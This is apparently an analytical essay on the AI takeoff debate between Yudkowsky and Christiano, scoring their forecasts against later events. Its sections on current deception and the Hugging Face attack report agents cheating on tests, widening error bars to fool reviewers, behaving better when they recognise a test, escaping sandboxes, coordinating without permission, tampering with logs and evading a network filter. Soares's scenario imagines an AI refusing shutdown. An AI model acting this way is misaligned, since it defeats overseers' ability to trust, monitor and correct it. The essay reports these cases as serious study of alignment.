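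A burst that lasts a century can still be too sudden for natural selection to respond to. AI developers can retrain a model several times a year, so a burst would have to end within weeks or months to be too sudden for them.

### Why abilities might generalize further

Even without a jump, Yudkowsky expected alignment to fall behind as AI moved further from what it was trained on. He argued that reality corrects false beliefs but doesn't correct bad goals in the same way. A false belief leads an AI to make wrong predictions, and training changes whatever produced them. But an AI may do exactly what its developers want in every training example and still have the wrong goal, so training has nothing to correct.

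Probability theory gives a simplified picture of the difference. Suppose a true belief gives a 90% probability to what actually happens each time, and a false one gives it 50%. After 20 independent predictions, the odds have moved in favor of the true belief by a factor of

(0.9/0.5)²⁰ ≈ 127,000

If the goals of doing what people want and winning their approval lead to the same action in every training example, the factor is 1, whether there are 20 examples or 20 million.

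Developers can improve on this by adding examples in which the two goals conflict. They might reward an AI for admitting a mistake that its reviewer would have missed. If the intended goal makes the admission 90% likely and the other makes it 10% likely, one example moves the odds by a factor of nine. Networks also don't treat all goals that fit their training equally, because they tend to learn some patterns more easily than others, though nobody knows whether this favors the goals that developers intend. But developers can't safely include an example in which the AI really could seize power without being stopped.

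Yudkowsky also thought the simple core he believed in would help an AI's abilities extend to new domains, but that no similar core would help its alignment extend to them. This part of his argument is only as strong as the case that such a core exists.

Other researchers argue that alignment generalizes further than abilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, attributes this view to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. People usually know what they want better than they know how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one, so an AI can learn people's wishes about things that nobody can yet do. This is a good reason to expect AI to understand what people want, but a weaker reason to expect it to care, because an AI that only wants approval also needs that understanding.

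### Soares's sharp left turn

Soares claimed that abilities generalize further than alignment, and he also expected a jump in abilities. He guessed that some team would eventually build an AI that could master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less by itself. In this scenario, the AI's alignment would prove shallow as its abilities leapt forward.

He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft. It also gives good answers to moral questions, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI starts to generalize much more widely. It still reasons accurately, as it was trained to, but it no longer accepts shutdown, because an AI can usually achieve more of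 almost any goal if it stays on.

Soares compared good reasoning to a well that many different kinds of training push an AI into. In this picture, the AI's goal is a "free parameter" that can take almost any value without making the AI reason worse, and there is no similar well for the goal its developers want. He wasn't necessarily talking about recursive self-improvement, and noted that people had far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

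He gave much less support for the claim that the sharp left turn would be sudden. When people told him that some larger organization would first have a slightly worse AI, he pointed out that humans, with their machines, had sharply broken the animal trends in speed, altitude and cargo capacity. He then said he would summarize his view instead of arguing further. His argument for suddenness therefore relies on the earlier comparison with chimpanzees and shares its weaknesses.

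Soares also expected AIs to do better on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, which he thought would create a false sense of security. He wrote that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but this doesn't mean that more intelligent chimpanzees would be more likely to give up hunger and eat only for the sake of reproduction. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't say in advance which levels.

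He admitted that this was inconvenient, since skeptics might remain skeptical until it was too late. Like the earlier arguments about surprises and smooth progress, this one also applies to his own side. If it is right, the behavior of today's models, good or bad, is no evidence of whether alignment will last.

### Whether humans are a fair example

The only full example of a sharp left turn is the human departure from *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for this alone. They never came to want it for its own sake, but they wanted food and sex, which led to much the same behavior. When people became able to think about fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

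Even this example is disputed. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who think evolution has done rather well because there are more than eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and most people still want children. The review argues that it is too early to judge because technology is still changing how people live. A birth rate of 1.5 children per woman would shrink a population by more than 95% over ten generations.

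Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because AI developers can deliberately shape what they train. If people had been bred for friendliness and obedience, he thought they would probably still be friendly and obedient across the situations people face today. The breeding might have kept working far beyond present human abilities if the smartest of the friendly people had carefully managed it. But breeders can see how friendly a dog is, and the dog doesn't know what they are selecting for, whereas an AI may know.

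A commenter on Soares's post argued more generally that any successful approach to alignment will use some difference between AI and evolution, so the human example can't show which approaches will fail unless someone examines those differences. The commenter also asked why AI should start pursuing goals coherently at about the same time as it becomes superhuman at science, even if the two have a common basis. Matter and energy, for example, are the same thing at a deep level, but mastering energy didn't let people make large amounts of matter. All the energy the world uses in a year would make only about seven tons.

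Pope offered the most detailed criticism of the example. He thinks human progress sped up because culture let people pass on what they had learned, which had previously gone to waste. In his illustration, a brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI development has no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover, because developers already put most of their effort into the learning itself.

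Pope argues that developers would get the same kind of turn only if they gave an inner learning process about a billion times more resources than the outer process that shapes it, left people's values out of its objective, and let it run unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can't learn much from the fact that its cars explode.

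He also denies that contraception is an example of a trained system misbehaving in new surroundings, because each person's brain learns mostly from scratch during that person's own life. People today have therefore been newly trained on new data, whereas the usual worry about AI is that a system trained in one environment will behave differently in another.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AI takes over AI research or because it gathers its own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study in advance. He thinks the second is riskier, since an AI that repeatedly changes its own training data might drift away from human values.

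*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that human evolution does provide some evidence. If human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, and people consciously tried to spread their genes, we would have found that reassuring, so what actually happened must be at least a little worrying. The response also compares AIs that choose their own training data to people who teach their children, the process that Pope thinks caused the jump in human abilities. A commenter on Pope's essay adds that human progress sped up again after farming began, and doubts that Pope's explanation of the first jump also explains this one.

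The response is right that evolution provides some evidence, but Pope's explanation, like Christiano's earlier one, makes that evidence weaker than Soares and Yudkowsky suggest.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* keeps their worry but drops the comparison with evolution. It describes an imaginary designer called Ev, who built human brains 100,000 years ago and gave them drives such as hunger and a liking for sweet things. She tested her design in Africa, where it worked well, and then left. If she returned today, she would find ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress hunger. Her design would be the same, but people had kept having ideas, rejecting the bad ones and building on the good ones, until they had created a world in which she had never tested it.

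The review argues that AI able to do all of this without human help would likewise create its own unfamiliar surroundings. It says Pope focused on how ideas are passed on and neglected the ability to judge them and keep building on them. This version doesn't require a sudden jump, and the author expects the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. The important difference from Ev is that AI developers can watch what happens and step in, as long as they still understand what the AI is doing.

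### Deception in current models

By 2026, developers could study deception in existing AIs instead of having to create deceptive ones for their experiments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found deception in about 25 of the 44 cases of misbehavior it analyzed. In five, the AI's actions could have fooled even users who looked more closely. On tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, at least 16% of successful attempts involved cheating. These figures don't show how often models deceive people in ordinary use, because METR examined cases of misbehavior and especially hard tasks.

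One agent cheated to get an answer, then widened its reported margin of error to make the answer look plausible. Its reasoning mentioned that a person might review the work. METR attributes such behavior to reinforcement learning that rewards results rather than honest effort. An AI trained this way has learned that a convincing wrong answer can earn the same reward as a right one. This is the problem of two goals fitting the same examples.

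Models have also become better at recognizing tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that extra training had greatly reduced hidden misbehavior. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and this seemed to explain part of the improvement. If a model behaves well only because it has recognized a test, the test doesn't show how it will behave elsewhere.

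These findings count against the idea that deception appears only in superintelligent AI, and they support Christiano's expectation that researchers could study it in weaker systems. But Yudkowsky allowed that deception might come early, and he expected about half of the problems to come after it. There is no complete list of the problems, so nobody can say how many are left.

### The attack on Hugging Face

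The most serious case so far began during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In July 2026 OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in separate *sandboxes*, computing environments meant to isolate them. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents needed less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept cheated answers, and also tried to tamper with logs. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring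 program worked.

One agent called the plan malicious and refused to take part, according to an excerpt in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the written record is not entirely reliable.

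This was a real failure of alignment, in systems that were nowhere near able to kill everyone. The agents escaped their isolation, cooperated without permission and tried to interfere with the records, which people might have expected only from much more capable AI. Yudkowsky's list warns that AIs will cooperate against people who try to play them off against each other, but he had in mind AIs advanced enough to reason about one another's code, while these agents needed only a message board. They were also working on the same test, which probably made cooperation easier than between AIs with different goals.

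The incident was not a sharp left turn. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to do well on a test, not to take power from OpenAI. The incident is also weak evidence about how an AI would behave if it could defeat its developers, since none of these agents could.

It also doesn't show that developers will notice failures in time. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In the example with 20 steps, the gradual path was safer only because developers found and fixed each failure before moving on. A week's delay did limited harm here, but it could be fatal with a more capable system.

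In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests it might be the last. If later agents learn to hide plans for such attacks, a year without incidents could mean either that the problem is solved or that people can no longer detect it.

### Whether today's fixes will work on stronger systems

Pope expects most current alignment methods to keep working as AI advances. He listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in AI, and did not expect a serious conflict in any of the 88 combinations. For example, a method that trains models on people's ratings should still work if developers change the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. He made an exception for methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. He proposed testing this by picking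 a method and an advance at random and checking whether the advance makes the method less effective.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that these methods and advances all involve models of roughly similar ability, while the worry is about much stronger ones. It says that relying on experiments with current systems "assumes the conclusion". That is too dismissive, because a method that has kept working through several large increases in ability is more likely to work after the next one than a method that has failed before. But this evidence gets weaker as the next increase gets larger, which is why a jump would matter so much.

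A more demanding test would develop a fix on one model and apply it, unchanged, to each stronger successor. Suppose every model would misbehave in 10% of tests without the fix. If the fix reduces this to 0.3% in the first model, 1% in the second and 3% in the third, it is losing its effect, even though it still reduces misbehavior in each one. Developers would also need to vary how realistic the tests are, so that they don't mistake a model's better recognition of tests for better behavior.

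Knowing what caused the misbehavior would also help, because blocking a message board doesn't change what agents have learned about getting a high score. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehavior, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would remove the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

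In the September incident, another OpenAI agent got around a network filter after the company had tightened its controls. This is discouraging, but it may only mean that the company had missed a weakness in its filters, not that an earlier change to the agents' behavior had stopped working. No fix has yet had to work on an AI that could overpower its developers, and Yudkowsky argues that the first attempt to make one work on such an AI has to succeed.

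## What each side predicted and what happened

Much of Yudkowsky's case is about AI that could overpower its developers, so events since 2021 could not have settled it. He and Christiano also looked for disagreements that would be settled sooner, but found very few. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to name any event in the following five years that he considered 75% likely and Christiano considered 25% likely.

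They also had trouble describing each other's views. Yudkowsky listed three developments that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right: some programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years. Christiano answered that he didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on one model until after the most dangerous period. The doubling was the only one left to bet on, and Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the end of the world was already close.

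### The Math Olympiad bet

Their one clear bet was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high school students. Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days, and they must prove their answers. About 8% of them win gold, which usually takes five complete solutions and sometimes four.

In November 2021, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if AI made shocking advances in proving theorems in 2023 and won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold at about 1% in 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025. He then looked through ten past contests, saw that a very impressive AI might have won gold in several of them, and raised his estimate. He published the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), giving an 8% chance that an AI "gets gold" in any contest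 from 2022 to 2025 and a 4% chance that one solves the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Forecasters on Metaculus also put the chance of gold at about 8%, and their median date for it was 2039.

AI came close in 2024, when two Google systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems. That was enough for silver, but they took up to three days on some problems. In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems within the contest's time limits and scored exactly the minimum for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

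His forecast about the hardest problem held up. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was about algebra and problem 3 was about combinatorics (the mathematics of arrangements), in which case he counted problem 3. This exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 was about combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest, and neither company's model solved it. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so these results don't count against him.

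Both men thought gold was unlikely. Forecasts are often scored by their surprise in bits, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and a lower score is better. Christiano's 8% scores 3.6 bits and Yudkowsky's 16% scores 2.6, so Yudkowsky did better by one bit. A forecast of 50% would have scored 1 bit, better than either.

### How far one bet should move a reader

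Christiano had written in advance that if he lost, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because gold would be a sign that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the steady scaling of models does. He also expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

To see what the first of these changes implies, write the odds of a hard takeoff as

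new odds = old odds × *P*(gold if hard takeoff) / *P*(gold if gradual takeoff)

A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1, so the ratio on the right must be 7/3. Combined with his overall estimate of 8%, this means he gave gold a chance of about 13% if the world was heading for a hard takeoff and 6% if it was heading for a gradual one. Other readers may think these two chances should be closer together.

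| How many times likelier gold is if a hard takeoff is coming | Probability of a hard takeoff, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 31% |
| 1.2 | 34% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 2.33 | 50% |

Christiano added that he would change his mind somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so even by his own plan, the loss should have left him below 50%.

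The ratio in the formula has to compare two kinds of takeoff, so it can't be calculated by dividing Yudkowsky's 16% by Christiano's 8%, which compares two forecasters. A gradualist who expected steady scaling to reach gold by 2025 would have made a better forecast than either man. One commenter on the bet thought most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%. Another objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question, and would have shifted the relative weight given to their views by only about 5%.

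Christiano also explained why losing the bet was only weak evidence against his view that progress is continuous in fields where many well-funded companies compete. Few people had invested in theorem proving, it mattered little to the economy, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He expects larger jumps in such fields, as with Go.

The bet was also lopsided. If AI had failed to win gold, Yudkowsky would have lost only about an eighth of a bit, because the two forecasts for that outcome, 92% and 84%, were close. Raising a reader's confidence in one man's view from 10% to 90% would require an 81-fold shift in the odds, which is more than six independent wins of one bit each, even if the forecasts represented the two views perfectly.

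### An easy set of problems

Some of the result was luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. He gave ratings between 5 and 25 to the five problems the models solved, and 50 to the one they failed. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and a Google language model had solved one rated 30 two months before the contest. So the five solutions did not show that models could solve harder problems than before, and the failure ruled out only an extremely rapid advance.

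Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. The models could submit only one answer to each problem, and none of the five proofs had logical gaps. A computer can't automatically check a proof written in ordinary language, so these proofs were a sign that AI was improving at work that is hard to grade.

Before the contest, Epoch AI (2025) warned that a medal was a "fickle metric" because the score needed for gold depends on how human contestants do. It gave a 5% chance that a language model would find a creative solution or solve either problem 3 or problem 6, which are usually the hardest. Language models then solved problem 3, but it was one of the easier problem 3s, and their solutions were straightforward. So a forecaster who knew the subject well was wrong on a technicality, as Christiano might have been about the hardest problem if he hadn't included his exception.

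However, Epoch AI was asking how much the contest added to what people already knew in mid-2025. Christiano had made his forecast more than three years earlier, when AI was far from solving most of these problems. If people learned little from the contest, that was because most of the surprising progress had happened before it.

### Too slow, but not necessarily too smooth

Shortly before the contest, Christiano discussed his forecast on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, where traders put the chance at 45%. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty partly because he knew the contest well from competing in it. But he said this was not the main explanation, because public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, meaning he had given such fast progress only about a 10% chance.

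This was an error about speed. Only a sudden leap would show that progress was also less smooth than Christiano expected. The best AI result rose from four problems in 2024 to five in 2025, with much less time allowed. Christiano had also guessed that an AI that won gold would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and he suspected that Yudkowsky would think a leap past human level more likely. The 2025 models scored exactly the minimum for gold.

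The kind of AI that won did surprise him. He had worried more that a traditional theorem prover would get an easy set of problems, and thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. He was right about those problems in 2025, but language models won gold without solving them. Yudkowsky had guessed that theorem proving lacked a key idea, like the search method that made AlphaGo possible. The reasoning models that arrived in 2024 might count as such an idea, although they came from the most crowded part of the industry.

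Yudkowsky also argued more generally that people who say something won't happen for five or ten years can seldom see more than about two years ahead, and this held up well. He asked Christiano whether, by the time gold was four years away, he would notice that it might be that close. Christiano expected to become less confident as AI got closer. Gold came three years and eight months after that exchange, and AI had won silver only a year before. Progress toward gold may have been fairly smooth, but experts could not predict it far enough ahead to give much warning.

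### Coding tools

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed Codex, an OpenAI model that had just begun writing computer programs. Christiano thought it was not yet useful. He expected its value to rise quickly to somewhere under $10 million a year, then keep "doubling every year thereafter". Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

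GitHub Copilot, the first major product built on Codex, went on sale in 2022. If coding tools earned $10 million that year and doubled annually, they would have earned $80 million in 2025 and $160 million in 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in *run-rate* revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. That one company's figure is more than 12 times Christiano's figure for all coding tools in 2025.

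Whether this growth was smooth is harder to judge. Claude Code reached $1 billion about six months after its general release, which looks like a jump if we consider only that product. But companies had been selling coding assistants for three years by then, and the models behind them had improved over many releases. Apart from the speed, this history fits Christiano's prediction well. He expected a series of poor assistants, each slightly better than the last, that would make programming much faster well before AI became dangerous.

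Yudkowsky offered to bet against a specific forecast for Codex by taking "literally anything else." Christiano replied that a fair bet would have to be on whether the value came in above or below some number, since a big jump in value was what would surprise him. If they had bet on Christiano's doubling line, Yudkowsky would have won, but so would anyone who had predicted equally smooth growth at a faster rate. Yudkowsky also said that if he had to bet on a large jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated field such as programming. The speed of growth there fits his view that regulation holds AI back elsewhere.

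### Nvidia's lead

Christiano was wrong about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. He believed it sold them for about ten times their cost because it had little competition, and predicted that "nvidia can't maintain that markup". He expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and suggested comparing it with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. Between September 2021 and October 2025, Nvidia's share price rose roughly ninefold, while TSMC's rose about two and a half times. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, more than twice as much as a year before.

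Christiano's prediction turned out worse than the stock market's, but Yudkowsky made no prediction here. He did ask how Nvidia had kept such a lead, which seemed to him not to fit the competitive world Christiano described. Christiano answered that the market for Nvidia's chips had been too small for anyone to try hard to catch up. Since then the market has become enormous, and Google and others have spent heavily on their own chips, yet Nvidia is still ahead.

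Nvidia's continued lead weakens the general claim that competition soon removes a large lead. Christiano also relies on that claim when he argues that no AI developer will get far ahead. It is weaker evidence about sudden takeoff, because Nvidia was already ahead in 2021 and a company can stay ahead for years in an industry whose products improve gradually.

### Investment and revenue

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply in their forecasts about money. In 2021 Christiano estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected investment to reach "something more like trillions" before AI became powerful enough to end the world, and thought AI revenue would probably be in the trillions by then too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment would grow that much only if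 AI could earn huge profits without regulators stopping it.

Capital spending by the largest technology companies has already moved much closer to the level Christiano imagined. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, and Amazon and Google's parent company later raised their plans further. Not all of this money is for AI, and the totals leave out other companies and countries. The 2026 figure is about 0.6% of world output, which is still well short of Christiano's "significant fraction".

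Revenue is further behind, and the latest figures are uncertain. OpenAI's chief financial officer said its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualized revenue was about $135 billion and would have to double about three times to reach $1 trillion.

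The reports conflict on how smooth the growth has been. A mid-August report put OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion, up from $20 billion at the end of 2025. That is about threefold growth a year, close to the previous year's pace. Growth to the reported $70 billion by late September would be about fivefold a year, with a rise of up to 75% in seven weeks. The two figures may not measure the same thing.

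Amodei said in May that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but that its revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. At the planned rate, both would have risen by 78% in three months, but they roughly tripled. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed betting on whether income from Codex would follow a smooth curve or a jumpier one, Yudkowsky asked how they could measure the difference. They never agreed on a measure, which they would have needed to judge a quarter like this one.

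Christiano's prediction about investment was better. He said clearly that it would grow enormously before the end, while Yudkowsky was skeptical. But Yudkowsky did not give a probability, and his model allowed for some of this growth. He said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal in 2031 without being AGI. He imagined self-driving cars, a much better Codex, and AI companions as a hundred-billion-dollar industry. He also thought AI might escape regulation, as Bitcoin had, and attract a trillion dollars of competing investment. Software has been the part of the economy where AI could most easily do both.

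### World output and Christiano's later odds

World output has grown by about 3% a year, with no visible acceleration from AI. Both men expected this at this stage, so it doesn't favor either view.

Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by at least 10% in some year before a catastrophe. That forecast is unresolved. Each year of ordinary growth is evidence against it only to the extent that AI is getting close to being dangerous.

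By 2026 Christiano gave only a 40% chance that takeoff would be "slow" by his own definition, according to someone who wrote about it a few days after speaking to him. He had earlier put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, so if this secondhand report is accurate, his odds against a slow takeoff have roughly tripled. That is a larger change than he had planned to make after losing the Olympiad bet.

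The report doesn't explain his reasons, but the change doesn't necessarily mean he now expects a jump in the technology. If AI improves faster than he expected while companies and governments adopt it at the usual pace, the economy has less time for the four-year doubling that his definition requires. A takeoff could therefore count as fast by Christiano's measure even if he was right that AI would improve smoothly and wrong only about how quickly.

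At least one later skeptic of Christiano's forecasts has called the smoothness so far mildly surprising. He would still bet at two to one that the main predictions in *Takeoff speeds* will fail, because he thinks the dispute was always about what happens once AI can do its own research. So far, almost none of the forecasts from 2021 and 2022 can be scored on that question.
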